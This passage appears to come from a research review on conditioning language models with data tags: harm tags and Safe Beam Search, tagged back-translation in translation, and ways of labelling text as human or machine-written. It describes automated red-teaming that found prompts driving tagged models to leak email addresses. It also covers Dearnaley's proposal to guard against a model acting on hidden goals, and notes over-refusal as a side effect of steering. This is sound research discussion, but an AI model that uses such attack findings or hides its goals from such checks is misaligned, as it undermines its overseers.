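Filtering remains common practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining. Cui and colleagues accept that filtering can suppress an unwanted ability, but they aimed to strengthen a desired one.

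People disagree about tagging mainly because a model trained on text with a bad tag can still write such text, and anyone who can insert the tag can ask for it. Korbak's models did tend to produce toxic text when given the bad tag. A developer can block the tag in its own software, but the model keeps what it learned, and blocking protects even less if outsiders have a copy of the model.

Removing harmful text does not guarantee a safe model either. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained them further on school mathematics, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of the requests, and the model pretrained only on text graded safest complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues think the second model had never learned to recognise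 harm or respond to it.

### Steering away from a tag

Maini and colleagues also used a tag that their software never puts in the prompt. They scored passages for harm and inserted a reserved token at random positions in only the harmful ones. The insertions amounted to 5 percent of each passage's length. The model therefore learned to predict the token in the middle of harmful text, much as a model learns to recognise a document's source when the tag comes at the end.

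Their sampling method, Safe Beam Search, turns this prediction into a way of steering. The software keeps several partial outputs, or beams, at once:

1. It extends each beam by several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended beam, it reads the probability that the harm tag would come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the beams that the model finds most likely as text, and repeats.

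For example, if four beams gave the tag probabilities of 1, 2, 20 and 40 percent, the software would drop the last two, however fluent they were. Because the ranking is only relative, two beams would survive even if all four gave the tag a probability of 40 percent or more. The method also depends on training the model to predict the tag, so a developer who masks the tag in the loss cannot use it.

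The full recipe, which added rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and moral lessons, cut the compliance rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Without the tag, the added text cut it to 20.0 percent, so the tag and the search seem to account for the rest of the drop. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30 percent. That model apparently also lacked the added text, so the timing of the tag probably explains only part of the gap between it and the full recipe.

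Steering away from harm can make a model refuse harmless requests. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Maini and colleagues found no such effect, although their introduction mentions a modest one. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested the same search with ten beams. When the tag and the other safety measures were introduced earlier in pretraining, models gave more helpful answers but also refused slightly more often. If the model itself produces the harm tag, generation stops, and the developer can show a prepared reply.

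In principle, a developer could steer away from a machine tag in the same way, by training the model to predict the tag within machine-written passages and discarding outputs that make the tag likely.

### How reliable a request is

Korbak and colleagues report that the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. An average of 0.0011 would result if all 4,096 samples scored slightly above zero, or if four or five were certainly toxic and the rest scored zero. Someone who needs one trustworthy answer cares about the share of outputs that are still bad, which the average doesn't show.

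Korbak and colleagues plotted several measures of the worst outputs, including the share of samples above a fixed level of toxicity, and found that the roughly tenfold improvement held there too. They give these results only as charts. Maini and colleagues report that 8.4 percent of harmful requests, or about one in twelve, still succeeded. For the base model, before any later training, the rate was 11 percent, compared with 44 percent for ordinary pretraining.

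Very low rates are hard to measure by sampling. If a model writes something dangerous once in 10,000 outputs, 4,096 samples will contain no example about two times in three. Even if none of the samples is dangerous, we can only conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.07 percent.

Neither figure measures how the model behaves when the prompt works against the tag. Korbak and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker, always placing the good tag before the attacking prompt. They started with a pool of provocative prompts and measured how badly the model responded to each. They then showed four of the most effective prompts to InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, and asked it to write more like them. They ran ten rounds, each adding 20 prompts to the pool.

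Over the whole pool, conditional training stayed up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and private data. Responses still got worse from round to round and had not levelled off by the tenth. The most damaging prompts that the attacker found tell a less favourable story:

| Average score of responses to the worst prompt found | Ordinary pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
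| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Private data (items per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style (violations per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On private data and code, the worst prompt for the tagged model scored worse than the worst prompt for the ordinary one. These are single extreme cases, and the code score also counts violations in the prompt itself. The private-data prompt is still instructive because it was a row of five email addresses, which made another address very likely. In training, the good tag never came directly before a sentence with a detected address, so the model had seen almost no examples of the tag with such a list.

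A label can also override the prompt. In one of the programming tests that Cui and colleagues used, each prompt includes a line of code that calls the requested function by name. Their model gave the function a different name 3.9 percent of the time without a label and 58.3 percent of the time with the "high" label. With the label, the new name was usually longer and more descriptive, and nearly all of the programs with a changed name failed. The score fell from 49.6 to 21.8 percent.

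Every other label lowered the score too, including "low". The only labelled documents in this model's training data were mathematics and code from two curated collections, so any label probably indicated the style of those collections as well as a grade. When Cui and colleagues put the first line of the function in the prompt, which fixed its name, the result reversed, and "high" scored 59.4 percent against 52.1 without a label.

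All of these tests put the tag in the same text stream as the prompt. Researchers have also run adversarial tests on designs with a separate channel for the tag.

### Asking for more than the data holds

A user can also combine tags, or ask for a grade, in a way that no training document does. Probability theory gives no answer here. The probability of a text x given a tag f is

p(x | f) = p(x, f) / p(f)

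and if no document carries f, this is zero divided by zero. Training adjusts the model only on contexts that occur, so its response to a new tag depends on how the network happens to generalise. A readable tag can still work, as the invented web addresses in the MeCo experiments did, but a new reserved token gives the model nothing to go on.

A label can work badly even when the training data contains examples of it. The "high" label that did badly on code covered only about 3.5 percent of the code documents. Cui and colleagues found that these documents were stylistically narrow, and that programs written after the label were longer and more often relied on outside libraries that the test did not provide. They suspect that their grading instructions, which they wrote for general prose, rewarded conventional, tidy-looking code, so asking for "high" produced that kind of code instead of the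 code that worked best.

Korbak and colleagues compare their method to the decision transformer, a sequence model from research on game-playing and robotics that trains on records of play, each marked with the score it earned. To make the model play well, a user gives it a high score as its tag, and it predicts the moves that would go with that score. Such models are called return-conditioned, because "return" is the field's word for total score.

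Such a request can fail when the score depends on luck. Suppose the records contain 1,000 plays of a safe move that always earns 5 points and 1,000 plays of a gamble that earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If we ask for 5 points, every matching record used the safe move, so the model plays it and gets 5. If we ask for 10, the 100 matching records are all gambles, so the model gambles every time and earns 1 point on average, even though its data contains scores of 10.

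The request for 10 fails because the score reflected luck as well as good play. If the gamble had always paid 10, asking for 10 would have worked. A request for 20 fails because no record matches it. The model might treat 20 as "even more than 10" and gamble, or it might do something unrelated to either move, and its training doesn't determine which.

A quality grader gives its highest grade to excellent documents and, by mistake, to some ordinary ones. When excellent documents are rare, the overrated ones can outnumber them. Asking a model for top-graded text then brings out the features that led to the mistaken grades. The same could happen with a human-authorship tag based on a detector's scores. Asking for the most human text would favour the features that raise the detector's score.

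The other problem is that a model may never have seen two familiar tags together. It may have seen many documents with a human tag and many with recent dates, but none with a human tag and a date after its training data ends. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a request close to this one, for future alignment research. The model might treat the two tags as separate facts and combine them sensibly. But if machines wrote most of the latest documents in its data, the date might lead it to produce machine-like text despite the human tag.

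## Tags that separate machine-made text from human text

Machine translation researchers have tagged machine-made training text since at least 2019. Some have also tried to make a translation system produce sentences that read as if a native speaker had written them. This is closer to requesting human-written text than anything in the experiments on web addresses or toxicity, though these translation systems are older and much narrower than large language models.

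### Making training pairs by machine

A translation system learns from sentence pairs, such as an English sentence and its German translation. Pairs are scarce, but German text on its own is plentiful. Back-translation turns that text into more pairs. For a system that translates English into German, it works like this:

1. Researchers train a reverse model, from German to English, on the genuine pairs.
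2. The reverse model translates a large body of German text into English.
3. The researchers pair each machine-made English sentence with the German sentence it came from, and train the English-to-German system on these pairs and the genuine ones together.

People wrote the German half of each new pair, so the system still learns German from human text. The English input is machine-made and contains the reverse model's errors and typical patterns.

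Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* that degrading the English inputs improved the final system by 1.7 BLEU points on average. They did this either by having the reverse model sample its words at random or by damaging its output afterwards. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. They attributed the gain to the greater variety of the degraded inputs.

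In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) at Google proposed a simpler explanation. The damage deletes some words, blanks out others and slightly shuffles the rest, so "Raise the child, love the child." might become "Raise child love child, the." Genuine pairs don't look like that, so the system can recognise a back-translated input and learn from it without picking up the reverse model's habits in its ordinary translations. If so, a plain label should work equally well. They put a reserved token in front of every back-translated English sentence, marking only that it came from a machine, and left the genuine pairs untagged.

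These are the average BLEU scores for translation from English:

| Training data | German | Romanian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With unmarked back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With damaged back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

The French results are the most relevant to provenance. Adding untagged synthetic pairs lowered the system's score by 3.6 points, while adding the same pairs with a tag raised it by 1.3, so the machine-made text helped only when a tag distinguished it from human text. Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once, and their French scores were lower than those Edunov and colleagues had published. Caswell and colleagues suspect that a flaw in their own set-up explains the gap.

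Three further tests support their explanation. A system trained only on back-translations scored about one point lower when they were damaged, so damage did not improve the data itself. Combining damage with a tag was no better than using either alone. When the researchers also damaged the genuine inputs, so that damage no longer identified the synthetic ones, adding a tag raised the score from 32.1 to 33.5.

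The tag may also let researchers repeat the process, using the improved system to build a better reverse model, make new back-translations with it, and train again. In Romanian, this second cycle improved the score by 0.7 points with tagged data and not at all with untagged data. In German it made no difference even with tags, and Caswell and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few runs.

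### When the machine writes the output

Back-translation uses machine-written text as the model's input, but a tag marking a web page as machine-written would come before text that the model learns to write. The matching case in translation is forward translation, where a system translates real English into German and researchers add the German to the training data.

Caswell and colleagues also tagged forward translations, but the tag made no substantial difference and often left the system about 0.2 points behind the untagged version. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) tested tagging on a reverse model trained partly on its own output. Training on that output raised the score by more than ten points, but tagging it added no significant gain.

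For a human or machine tag on pretraining documents, these two null results deserve more weight than the gains in the table, because here the tagged text is the text the system learns to produce. They are not decisive, since BLEU may miss the difference between natural and machine-like wording and neither experiment had people rate the output.

### What the tag came to mean

Caswell and colleagues also translated genuine English sentences with the tag in front, as if a machine had written them. The average score fell by 2.9 points. The system left its output in English 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent without the tag. The share of words that the output had in common with the input rose from 9 to 11 percent. In the training data, that share was about 11 percent for back-translated pairs and 6 percent for genuine pairs.

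People wrote every German sentence that followed the tag in training. The tag described only the input, but the system also associated it with everything else the tagged sentence pairs had in common.

*Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) investigates the cause of the gain from tagging. About half of the standard test material is English translated from another language. Translators tend to write simpler and more standard sentences than authors do, a style linguists call translationese. Machine translations share many of its features, so the paper scores original and translated inputs separately.

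Training on untagged back-translations improved results on translated inputs but hurt them on original ones. On original English sentences from the 2014 French test, the score was 38.2 with no back-translations, 26.1 with untagged ones and 39.7 with tagged ones. The system had adapted to machine-like input, and the tag limited that adaptation to tagged inputs. Tagging original test sentences lowered scores by between 2 and 11 points, while tagging human translations raised scores in six tests out of eight. The tag worked on human translations, even though it marked machine-made text in training, because the system had learned to associate it with a style.

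The tag had almost no effect with only 200,000 genuine pairs and a million back-translations. With up to 150 million back-translations, it prevented a larger loss, but scores remained below those of systems that used fewer. Even with the tag, the amount of synthetic text still affected translation quality. This matters for web pretraining, where the machine-made share may keep growing.

*On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation* (Edunov et al., 2019) had already questioned this kind of account. For both original and translated inputs, professional translators preferred the output of systems that used back-translation because it was more fluent. Edunov and colleagues argue that BLEU doesn't reflect this preference when the input is original text because the reference is then itself a translation, so a system that writes natural German loses points for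 not sounding translated.

If they are right, some of the damage that Marie and colleagues measured may be an artefact of the score. Some of the tag's benefit may be too, since the tag could raise the score by moving the output back towards the translated style of the references. Caswell and colleagues and Marie and colleagues relied on BLEU alone. There is strong evidence that the tag changes what a system writes, but weaker evidence that readers prefer the result.

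### Asking for natural text

A multilingual neural machine translation (NMT) system uses a tag to learn which language to write. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) treated natural French and translated French as two languages and gave each a tag, so that a user could ask for either style.

The goal was to translate original English into natural French. No training pair shows this, because at least one half of every pair is a translation. The system was trained on original English with translated French and on translated English with natural French, so it had to combine the original English of the first kind of pair with the natural French of the second. The previous section described the same problem for a human tag combined with a future date.

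Most pairs also carry no record of which half came first, so the researchers trained a classifier to guess. They trained it on French news, which they assumed was mostly original, and on machine translations of English news, which stood in for human translations. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. It labelled 47 percent of the French training sentences as natural.

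The researchers trained a second classifier on French sentences they had translated into English and back, which kept the subject matter the same in both classes. It scored only 0.68, so some of the first classifier's success may have come from topics, such as American politics, rather than style.

Bilingual raters whose native language was French then judged the translations of original English sentences. They rated how well each one conveyed the meaning on a six-point scale:

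| System and request | BLEU | Meaning conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without tags | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Tagged, asked for translated style | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged, asked for natural style | 41.5 | 4.72 |

The request for natural text produced the lowest BLEU score and the highest human rating. In side-by-side comparisons of fluency, raters preferred the natural translation 31.9 percent of the time and the untagged system's 26.6 percent, and otherwise called them equal. For example, the untagged system translated "tax free" word for word as *libre d'impôt*, while the natural request gave *pas imposable*, the more common phrase in French documents.

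The effect is modest. Agreement between the raters was low. Both tagged requests beat the untagged system on meaning, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so much of the gain came from training with tags at all rather than from which tag was requested. Measures of style barely changed. The proportion of distinct words, which is usually lower in translations, rose from 0.258 to 0.260.

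The result also did not hold for German, where requesting natural text lowered BLEU from 36.3 to 28.3, and the tagged system did no better than the untagged one even when the request matched the test material. Riley and colleagues suspect that the German data, about 5 million sentence pairs against 41 million for French, was too small to divide. They report human ratings only for French, so we can't tell how much of the drop in German BLEU reflects worse translations.

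They also tried simpler labels. One rule compared the lengths of the two sentences in each pair, because translators tend to keep close to the length of the source. Tags from this rule had the opposite of the intended effect. On text originally in French, the request for natural style scored 36.2, against 44.5 for the untagged system. The researchers think the rule picked up some accidental feature of the data, and call tagging "dangerous when it does not correspond well with the desired feature".

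Their work also changes how we should read the back-translation tag. The target side of a back-translated pair is always text that a French or German author wrote, whereas in a genuine pair it is often a translation. The tag for machine-made input therefore also marks natural output. When Riley and colleagues used the tag to request such output, the BLEU score rose from 47.5 to 49.8 on text originally written in French and fell from 40.8 to 38.4 on text originally written in English. BLEU's penalty on natural wording may explain part of the loss that Caswell and colleagues saw when they did the same, but the sentences their model left in English are a real fault.

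### Which later systems kept the tag

Tagging spread, though some researchers separated the data in other ways. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) separated machine-made and human data by pretraining on one and fine-tuning on the other. On Vietnamese and English, this method beat tagging by 1.78 points, while tagging scored about the same as unmarked back-translation. On English and German, tagging gained 1.88 points over unmarked data. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) kept the tag and reports a gain of 1.9 points.

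The largest test was in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's effort to translate among some 200 languages. Its training data included sentence pairs mined from the web and back-translations from a multilingual neural model and older statistical systems. *No Language Left Behind* compared using no tags, one tag for all mined and back-translated data, and a separate tag for each source. It scored translations with chrF++, which mainly counts shared runs of characters and so also suits languages that do not put spaces between words.

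| Translation direction | No tags | One tag | A tag per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English, all languages | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| From English, languages with very little data | 31.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Into English, all languages | 54.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Between other languages | 40.8 | 40.7 | 41.1 |

The team's human ratings suggest that people can usually notice a difference of half a point. By that standard, one tag helped noticeably when English was involved, and separate tags added little more. The languages with very little data gained most, which seems to conflict with what Marie and colleagues found, that the tag hardly matters when data is scarce. This is possibly because the Meta model learned all its languages together and so had plenty of data overall.

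Fewer papers have used the natural and translated tags. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) uses them as a baseline for translation into Dutch, alongside methods that rerank several candidate translations with a classifier or rewrite a finished translation. It tests two amounts of natural Dutch, on the hypothesis that more of it makes translations more natural but less accurate.

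### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

Caswell and colleagues knew which sentences were machine-made because they had generated them, but nobody knows this about a scraped web page. Riley and colleagues had to guess the style of each text. Their experiment shows that a fairly good classifier can be enough for a model to produce the requested style, while a bad labeling rule can make it produce the opposite one. However, they only distinguished two styles of human writing, in news and similar material, and the web has many kinds of machine author.

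Translation is also a narrow task, because the English sentence determines the meaning of the French one and a tag can only influence the wording. A base model that continues the title of a research paper also has to supply the claims, so the human tag would have to determine what the paper's author knows and wants. Riley and colleagues' results concern choices of wording, such as *pas imposable* or *libre d'impôt*, and aren't evidence about whether a tag can make an argument honest.

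These translation experiments also asked only for text that people can write. Native speakers write natural French, the training data contained a lot of it, and nothing in an English news sentence made a French author implausible. But Hubinger and colleagues want a human tag to work for research that nobody has written yet, where the quality of the work is itself evidence of a machine author.

Anyone judging the natural request by BLEU score alone would have rejected it, because the reference texts had the style that the request was meant to avoid. For the same reason, a test of a human tag needs reference texts that do not already favour either human or machine-made text.

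### Mixing human and machine text in pretraining

Language model researchers have mostly treated machine-made text as a threat to quality. Models get worse when they train on their own output over successive generations, a decline known as model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that, in a simple statistical model, collapse always happens when training uses only synthetic data. If real data is mixed in, the model stays close to the original distribution only if the amount of synthetic data is chosen carefully.

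In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pretrained language models on mixtures of human and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. They suggest editing some of the tokens in human documents instead of generating whole new documents, and prove that, under their assumptions, this keeps the error from growing without limit.

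Another remedy, from *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), uses a detector's scores to set how often each document is sampled for training, which keeps the share of human text high. Models trained this way kept their quality while the baseline got worse, and they did better than models trained only on human text. Machine text can therefore be useful in pretraining if developers choose the right documents.

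None of these three studies tags the machine text or tests prompting a model for human-written text. They change which text the model trains on, whereas tags would let it train on everything and learn to distinguish the two kinds. The French translation result suggests that tagging could work better than leaving the mixture unmarked, but the null results for machine-made output suggest otherwise.

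To test these tags directly, researchers could generate part of a pretraining corpus themselves, so that the labels were certain, and train one model with tags and another without. They could then ask the tagged model for human text, using both neutral prompts and prompts that look machine-written, and compare the results with real human documents. To learn whether the tag controls more than style, they would also need a separate test on claims that differ between the two sources, such as a false claim that appears only in the machine-written documents.

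### Dearnaley's locked AI mode

Some writers have argued for more ambitious uses of author tags but have not presented results. Dearnaley (2024), in *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, wants to use the tags in the opposite direction from Hubinger and colleagues. He thinks human authors are the problem, because the people who wrote the web lie, seek power and commit crimes when it suits them. A model that imitates them will be roughly as trustworthy as a person, which he considers manageable if the model has human-level ability and likely disastrous if it is far more capable.

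His solution is a synthetic training set with human and AI characters. The humans behave as real people do, and the AI characters always act for the good of humanity as a whole. Everything the AI characters say, think or do appears between an opening and a closing AI tag. When they quote a person, a second pair of tags surrounds the quotation. Whenever a human behaves badly, an AI narrator comments on it. If a quoted bombing suspect starts to explain how to trigger a device, the AI character breaks off the quotation and summarises the rest.

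Each of the four tags is a single token, so software can track which mode the model is in and block invalid switches. Every generation begins with the opening AI tag. The closing tag would return the model to human mode, so if the model produces it, the software treats it as a warning and stops the output. The model can still understand and quote people, but it never generates text in human mode.

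Dearnaley bases his optimism on the experiments by Korbak and colleagues with good and bad tags, and acknowledges that their models and tasks were far simpler. He estimates that a human-level model might need a quadrillion tokens, or about ten billion books. Hiring people to write them at $10,000 a book would cost $100 trillion. Having AI systems write and check the text would cost about $40 billion at 2024 prices, compared with his estimate of around $100 billion for the training run.

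Dearnaley has suggested that making 10, 1 or even 0.1 percent of the training text synthetic might be enough to teach the model what the AI tag means, with the rest in human mode. He had earlier proposed that people write less than 0.1 percent of the text. He expects a larger synthetic share to work better, with diminishing returns. At 0.1 percent, his prices imply that this share would cost about $40 million if AI systems wrote it and $100 billion if people did.

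No experiment has tested how small the share can be for something as abstract as a motive. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, the "high" label on code came to stand for the narrow style of the few documents that carried it. A small set of virtuous AI characters could likewise teach the model a manner of speaking. For the tag to mean more than that, the characters would have to behave well in a wide range of situations.

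The main weakness is that the software can control the tags but not the motives behind the words. Dearnaley says the scheme would clearly fail if the model began to act on other goals without first closing the AI tag. He expects this to be extremely rare, because the training set would contain no examples of it. But the training text would come from AI systems that he describes as not fully aligned, so its accuracy depends on how well their checkers catch subtle self-interest.

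As a safeguard, Dearnaley suggests having several models check one another, on the condition that they don't share errors. If each of three models has the wrong motives 1 percent of the time and they fail independently, at least two will have the wrong motives at once about 0.03 percent of the time. Copies of one model that read the same misleading argument would probably fail together.

Dearnaley's disagreement with Hubinger and colleagues is partly about which AI systems the tag covers. They fear a machine author whose goals nobody knows, while the developer specifies the AI characters in Dearnaley's proposal. A developer who used one tag for both these characters and machine text from the web would lose the distinction that the proposal depends on.

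### Separating characters by tag

In the essay *Tags make them smart, Tags make them safe*, Sebastian Nicolas Müller (2025) proposes tagging documents with facts such as address, date and author, and training the assistant as one more character with its own tags. He argues that without tags, a model that can't infer the source falls back on the most common continuation, so characters blur together. He also argues that tags would let a developer train the assistant heavily without weakening the model's ability to write as anyone else.

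He calls the essay extremely speculative, and he learned only after writing it that Gao and colleagues had already tested metadata conditioning. Their results support the claim that a source tag affects what a model writes, but the team did not test whether training one character leaves the others unchanged.

Müller also considers the main objection, that a model which always sees the source may lose the ability to infer it. He suggests leaving out the tags on 10 or 20 percent of the data and putting some tags after the text. He speculates that this might even make the model better at guessing sources than ordinary training would. The results of Higuchi and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because they found failures on short prompts even though half of their training data was untagged.

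A model that learns to refuse requests for drug recipes also has to represent a character who would answer them, and a clever prompt may bring that character out. Müller's most interesting suggestion is to train the refusing character under one set of tags and its opposite under another, so that the two stay apart. He admits that if the separation fails, this "might just be active anti-safety training", because the developer would have deliberately trained the character it most wanted to avoid.

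## Where human and machine labels come from

A developer who wants to tag a web crawl has no record of who wrote each page, so it must infer each label from the page's date, address or byline, from what the author declares, from a mark left by a machine, or from the writing style.

Any of these sources can mislabel documents in two ways, so we need to measure both the share of machine-written documents tagged as human and the share of human-written documents tagged as machine. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors. If 30 percent of a crawl were machine-written and a developer tagged every page as human, the labels would be 70 percent accurate even though every machine-written page was mislabeled.

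### Dates and web addresses

A document's age is the most dependable evidence that a human wrote it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a page that a crawler saved in 2019 can't contain text from it. The crawl date is better evidence than a date printed on the page, because a site can print any date. People who build detectors also rely on age. To train its detector, *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) took human scientific passages only from papers whose recorded versions all predate 2021.

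Some older text is also machine-made, because the web already contained machine translations and pages filled in from templates. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. In the months before generative AI became popular, it flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of articles. They think these flags were most likely false alarms, though grammar checkers, translation software or "article spinners", which reword existing text, may explain some of them.

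Publication records are less precise than crawl dates. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found that bibliographic databases date an article 1 January when they have only its year. This affected about 8.5 percent of articles in the 229 engineering journals the study followed over time. If a developer tags everything published before March 2023 as human, an article from December 2023 with only its year on record would be dated 1 January 2023 and get the human tag.

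Dates can't show whether a person or a machine wrote a newer document, because both now produce text. If the human tag appeared only on old pages, the model could also learn to associate it with old news and topics.

A web address covers new pages, but it identifies a publisher, and most publishers now print both kinds of text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 9.1 percent as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. It was under 1 percent at papers owned by Hearst and over 15 percent at those owned by Boone Newsmedia. (Two of the co-authors work for Pangram's maker, and all these figures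 are the detector's judgements, not confirmed cases.)

A developer could build a fairly clean human tag from a list of publishers that rarely run AI-generated text, but the list would need constant checking. In the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the share of pieces flagged for AI use rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. Rates also differed between sections of the same papers. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of their opinion pieces but only 0.7 percent of their other articles.

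### Bylines

A byline names the person who takes responsibility for a text, who may not have written its sentences. Academic publishing-ethics bodies decided in 2023 that an AI system cannot be an author, so a paper's byline lists only people, no matter how much of the paper a machine wrote. The byline is therefore no evidence of who wrote it.

A newspaper byline does not guarantee that a person wrote the article. Russell and colleagues found text flagged as AI-generated under the names of 1,453 of 34,608 writers. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, published only AI-generated articles, under the names of invented reporters. Most of the flagged opinion pieces came from guests such as politicians, executives and scientists, and almost none came from regular columnists.

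An author's past work is not a reliable guide to whether they wrote their newer work without AI. Among a group of reporters Russell and colleagues tracked, average AI use rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues compared the papers of 23,404 scientists who had been first authors both before 2023 and afterwards, and 77 percent had more machine-like scores in the later period. A human byline also does not show that the quotations are human-written. Russell and colleagues describe a human-written article in which an official's quote was AI-generated, perhaps without the reporter's knowledge.

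### What authors declare

Many publishers now ask authors to declare their use of AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70 percent had an AI policy, nearly all of which required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43 percent by early 2025, when estimated AI use was about 40 times as high.

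Other researchers have checked declarations directly against a detector. Wolfrath and colleagues did so for *JAMA Network Open*, and Russell and colleagues looked for a declaration in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, measured detected AI use in submissions to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, takes the disclosure figure for those journals from a *Nature* report.

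| Publications | Detected or estimated AI use | Declared AI use |
|---|---|---|
| US newspapers, summer 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | 9.1% of articles | 7 of 200 flagged articles (3.5%) |
| *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 2.7% of articles | 6 of 195 flagged articles (3.1%) |
| Cancer journals, 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale; Price) | 23% of abstracts | Under 25% of authors |
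| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | About 17%, implied by the 40:1 ratio | 0.43% of papers |

The rows are not strictly comparable. He and Bu, for instance, estimated AI use for the whole group of papers from word frequencies, and their method can't identify which papers used it. But all four show far more AI use than disclosure. He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know what the rules cover and that others fear a harsher review if they admit to using AI.

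Disclosure of AI use is rising unevenly. According to *AI and the research assistant* (2026), the share of economics working papers declaring AI use grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in the second half of 2026. In engineering journals the share reached 3.7 percent in 2025, but Cokyasar found that one publisher accounted for four in five of those statements. A set of 31 words typical of chatbots appeared about twice as often in that year's engineering abstracts as expected from the trend before ChatGPT.

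A declaration is good evidence that a machine took part, but it doesn't reliably show that the machine wrote the text. Of the 15 *JAMA Network Open* articles that declared help with writing, the detector flagged only six as more than 10 percent AI-generated. A crude search for declarations would also produce false labels. Cokyasar had to separate authors' statements that they had used a language model from mentions of language models as a subject, and Wolfrath and colleagues read each match and dropped those about writing code.

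Disclosure does almost nothing to keep AI text out of articles tagged human. If a developer tagged newspaper articles as machine-written only when they carried a declaration, and the 200 articles that Russell and colleagues checked were typical, AI text would still make up about 8.8 percent of the articles tagged human, compared with 9.1 percent of all articles.

### Detectors

A detector uses only the text itself, so a developer can run it on every page in a crawl. It scores each text, and the developer labels those above a chosen threshold as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text, so researchers often report the share of machine text caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human text.

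By this measure the best detectors are now very good. RAID is a public benchmark that includes machine text altered to evade detection. On its September 2026 leaderboard, which Li and colleagues reproduce, Grammarly's commercial detector caught 98.2 percent of the machine text, QuillBot's caught 98.1 percent and GPTZero's caught 92.9 percent. MELD, the detector Li and colleagues built, caught 99.2 percent. RADAR, an older free detector, caught 43.1 percent.

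A detector can also become outdated when new models appear. Li and colleagues generated texts with four recent chat models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. MELD detected 99.7 percent of them, and ModernBERT-Detect, another trained classifier, detected 95.5 percent. Fast-DetectGPT, which looks for text that a language model finds unusually predictable, detected 17.0 percent. Binoculars, which works on a similar principle, detected 0.6 percent, a lower rate than the one at which it flagged human text. Li and colleagues built both MELD and this test, so independent results would be more convincing.

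Older text shows how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. Evanko and Di Natale ran their detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted between 2021 and the autumn of 2022, and it wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22 percent. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.10 percent.

A detector's false-alarm rate can change greatly with the kind of writing. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) tested small classifiers on text unlike their training data. One classifier wrongly flagged 1 of 1,199 human-written news stories (0.08 percent) but 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions (17 percent). Morloher and colleagues warn that the two tests are hard to compare because the machine-written texts came from different generators, but this doesn't affect the false-alarm rates, which depend only on the human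 texts. The result shows that false alarms can rise sharply in a new domain, but the 17 percent isn't an estimate for current products because these are small classifiers trained on text from early chatbots.

The classifier seems to have associated formal, impersonal prose with machines. It also labeled 52 percent of the machine-written news as human. In the examples Morloher and colleagues examined, invented names of people and places pushed the score towards "human". Errors like these would leave too little encyclopedic prose and too much confident fabrication in the text tagged as human.

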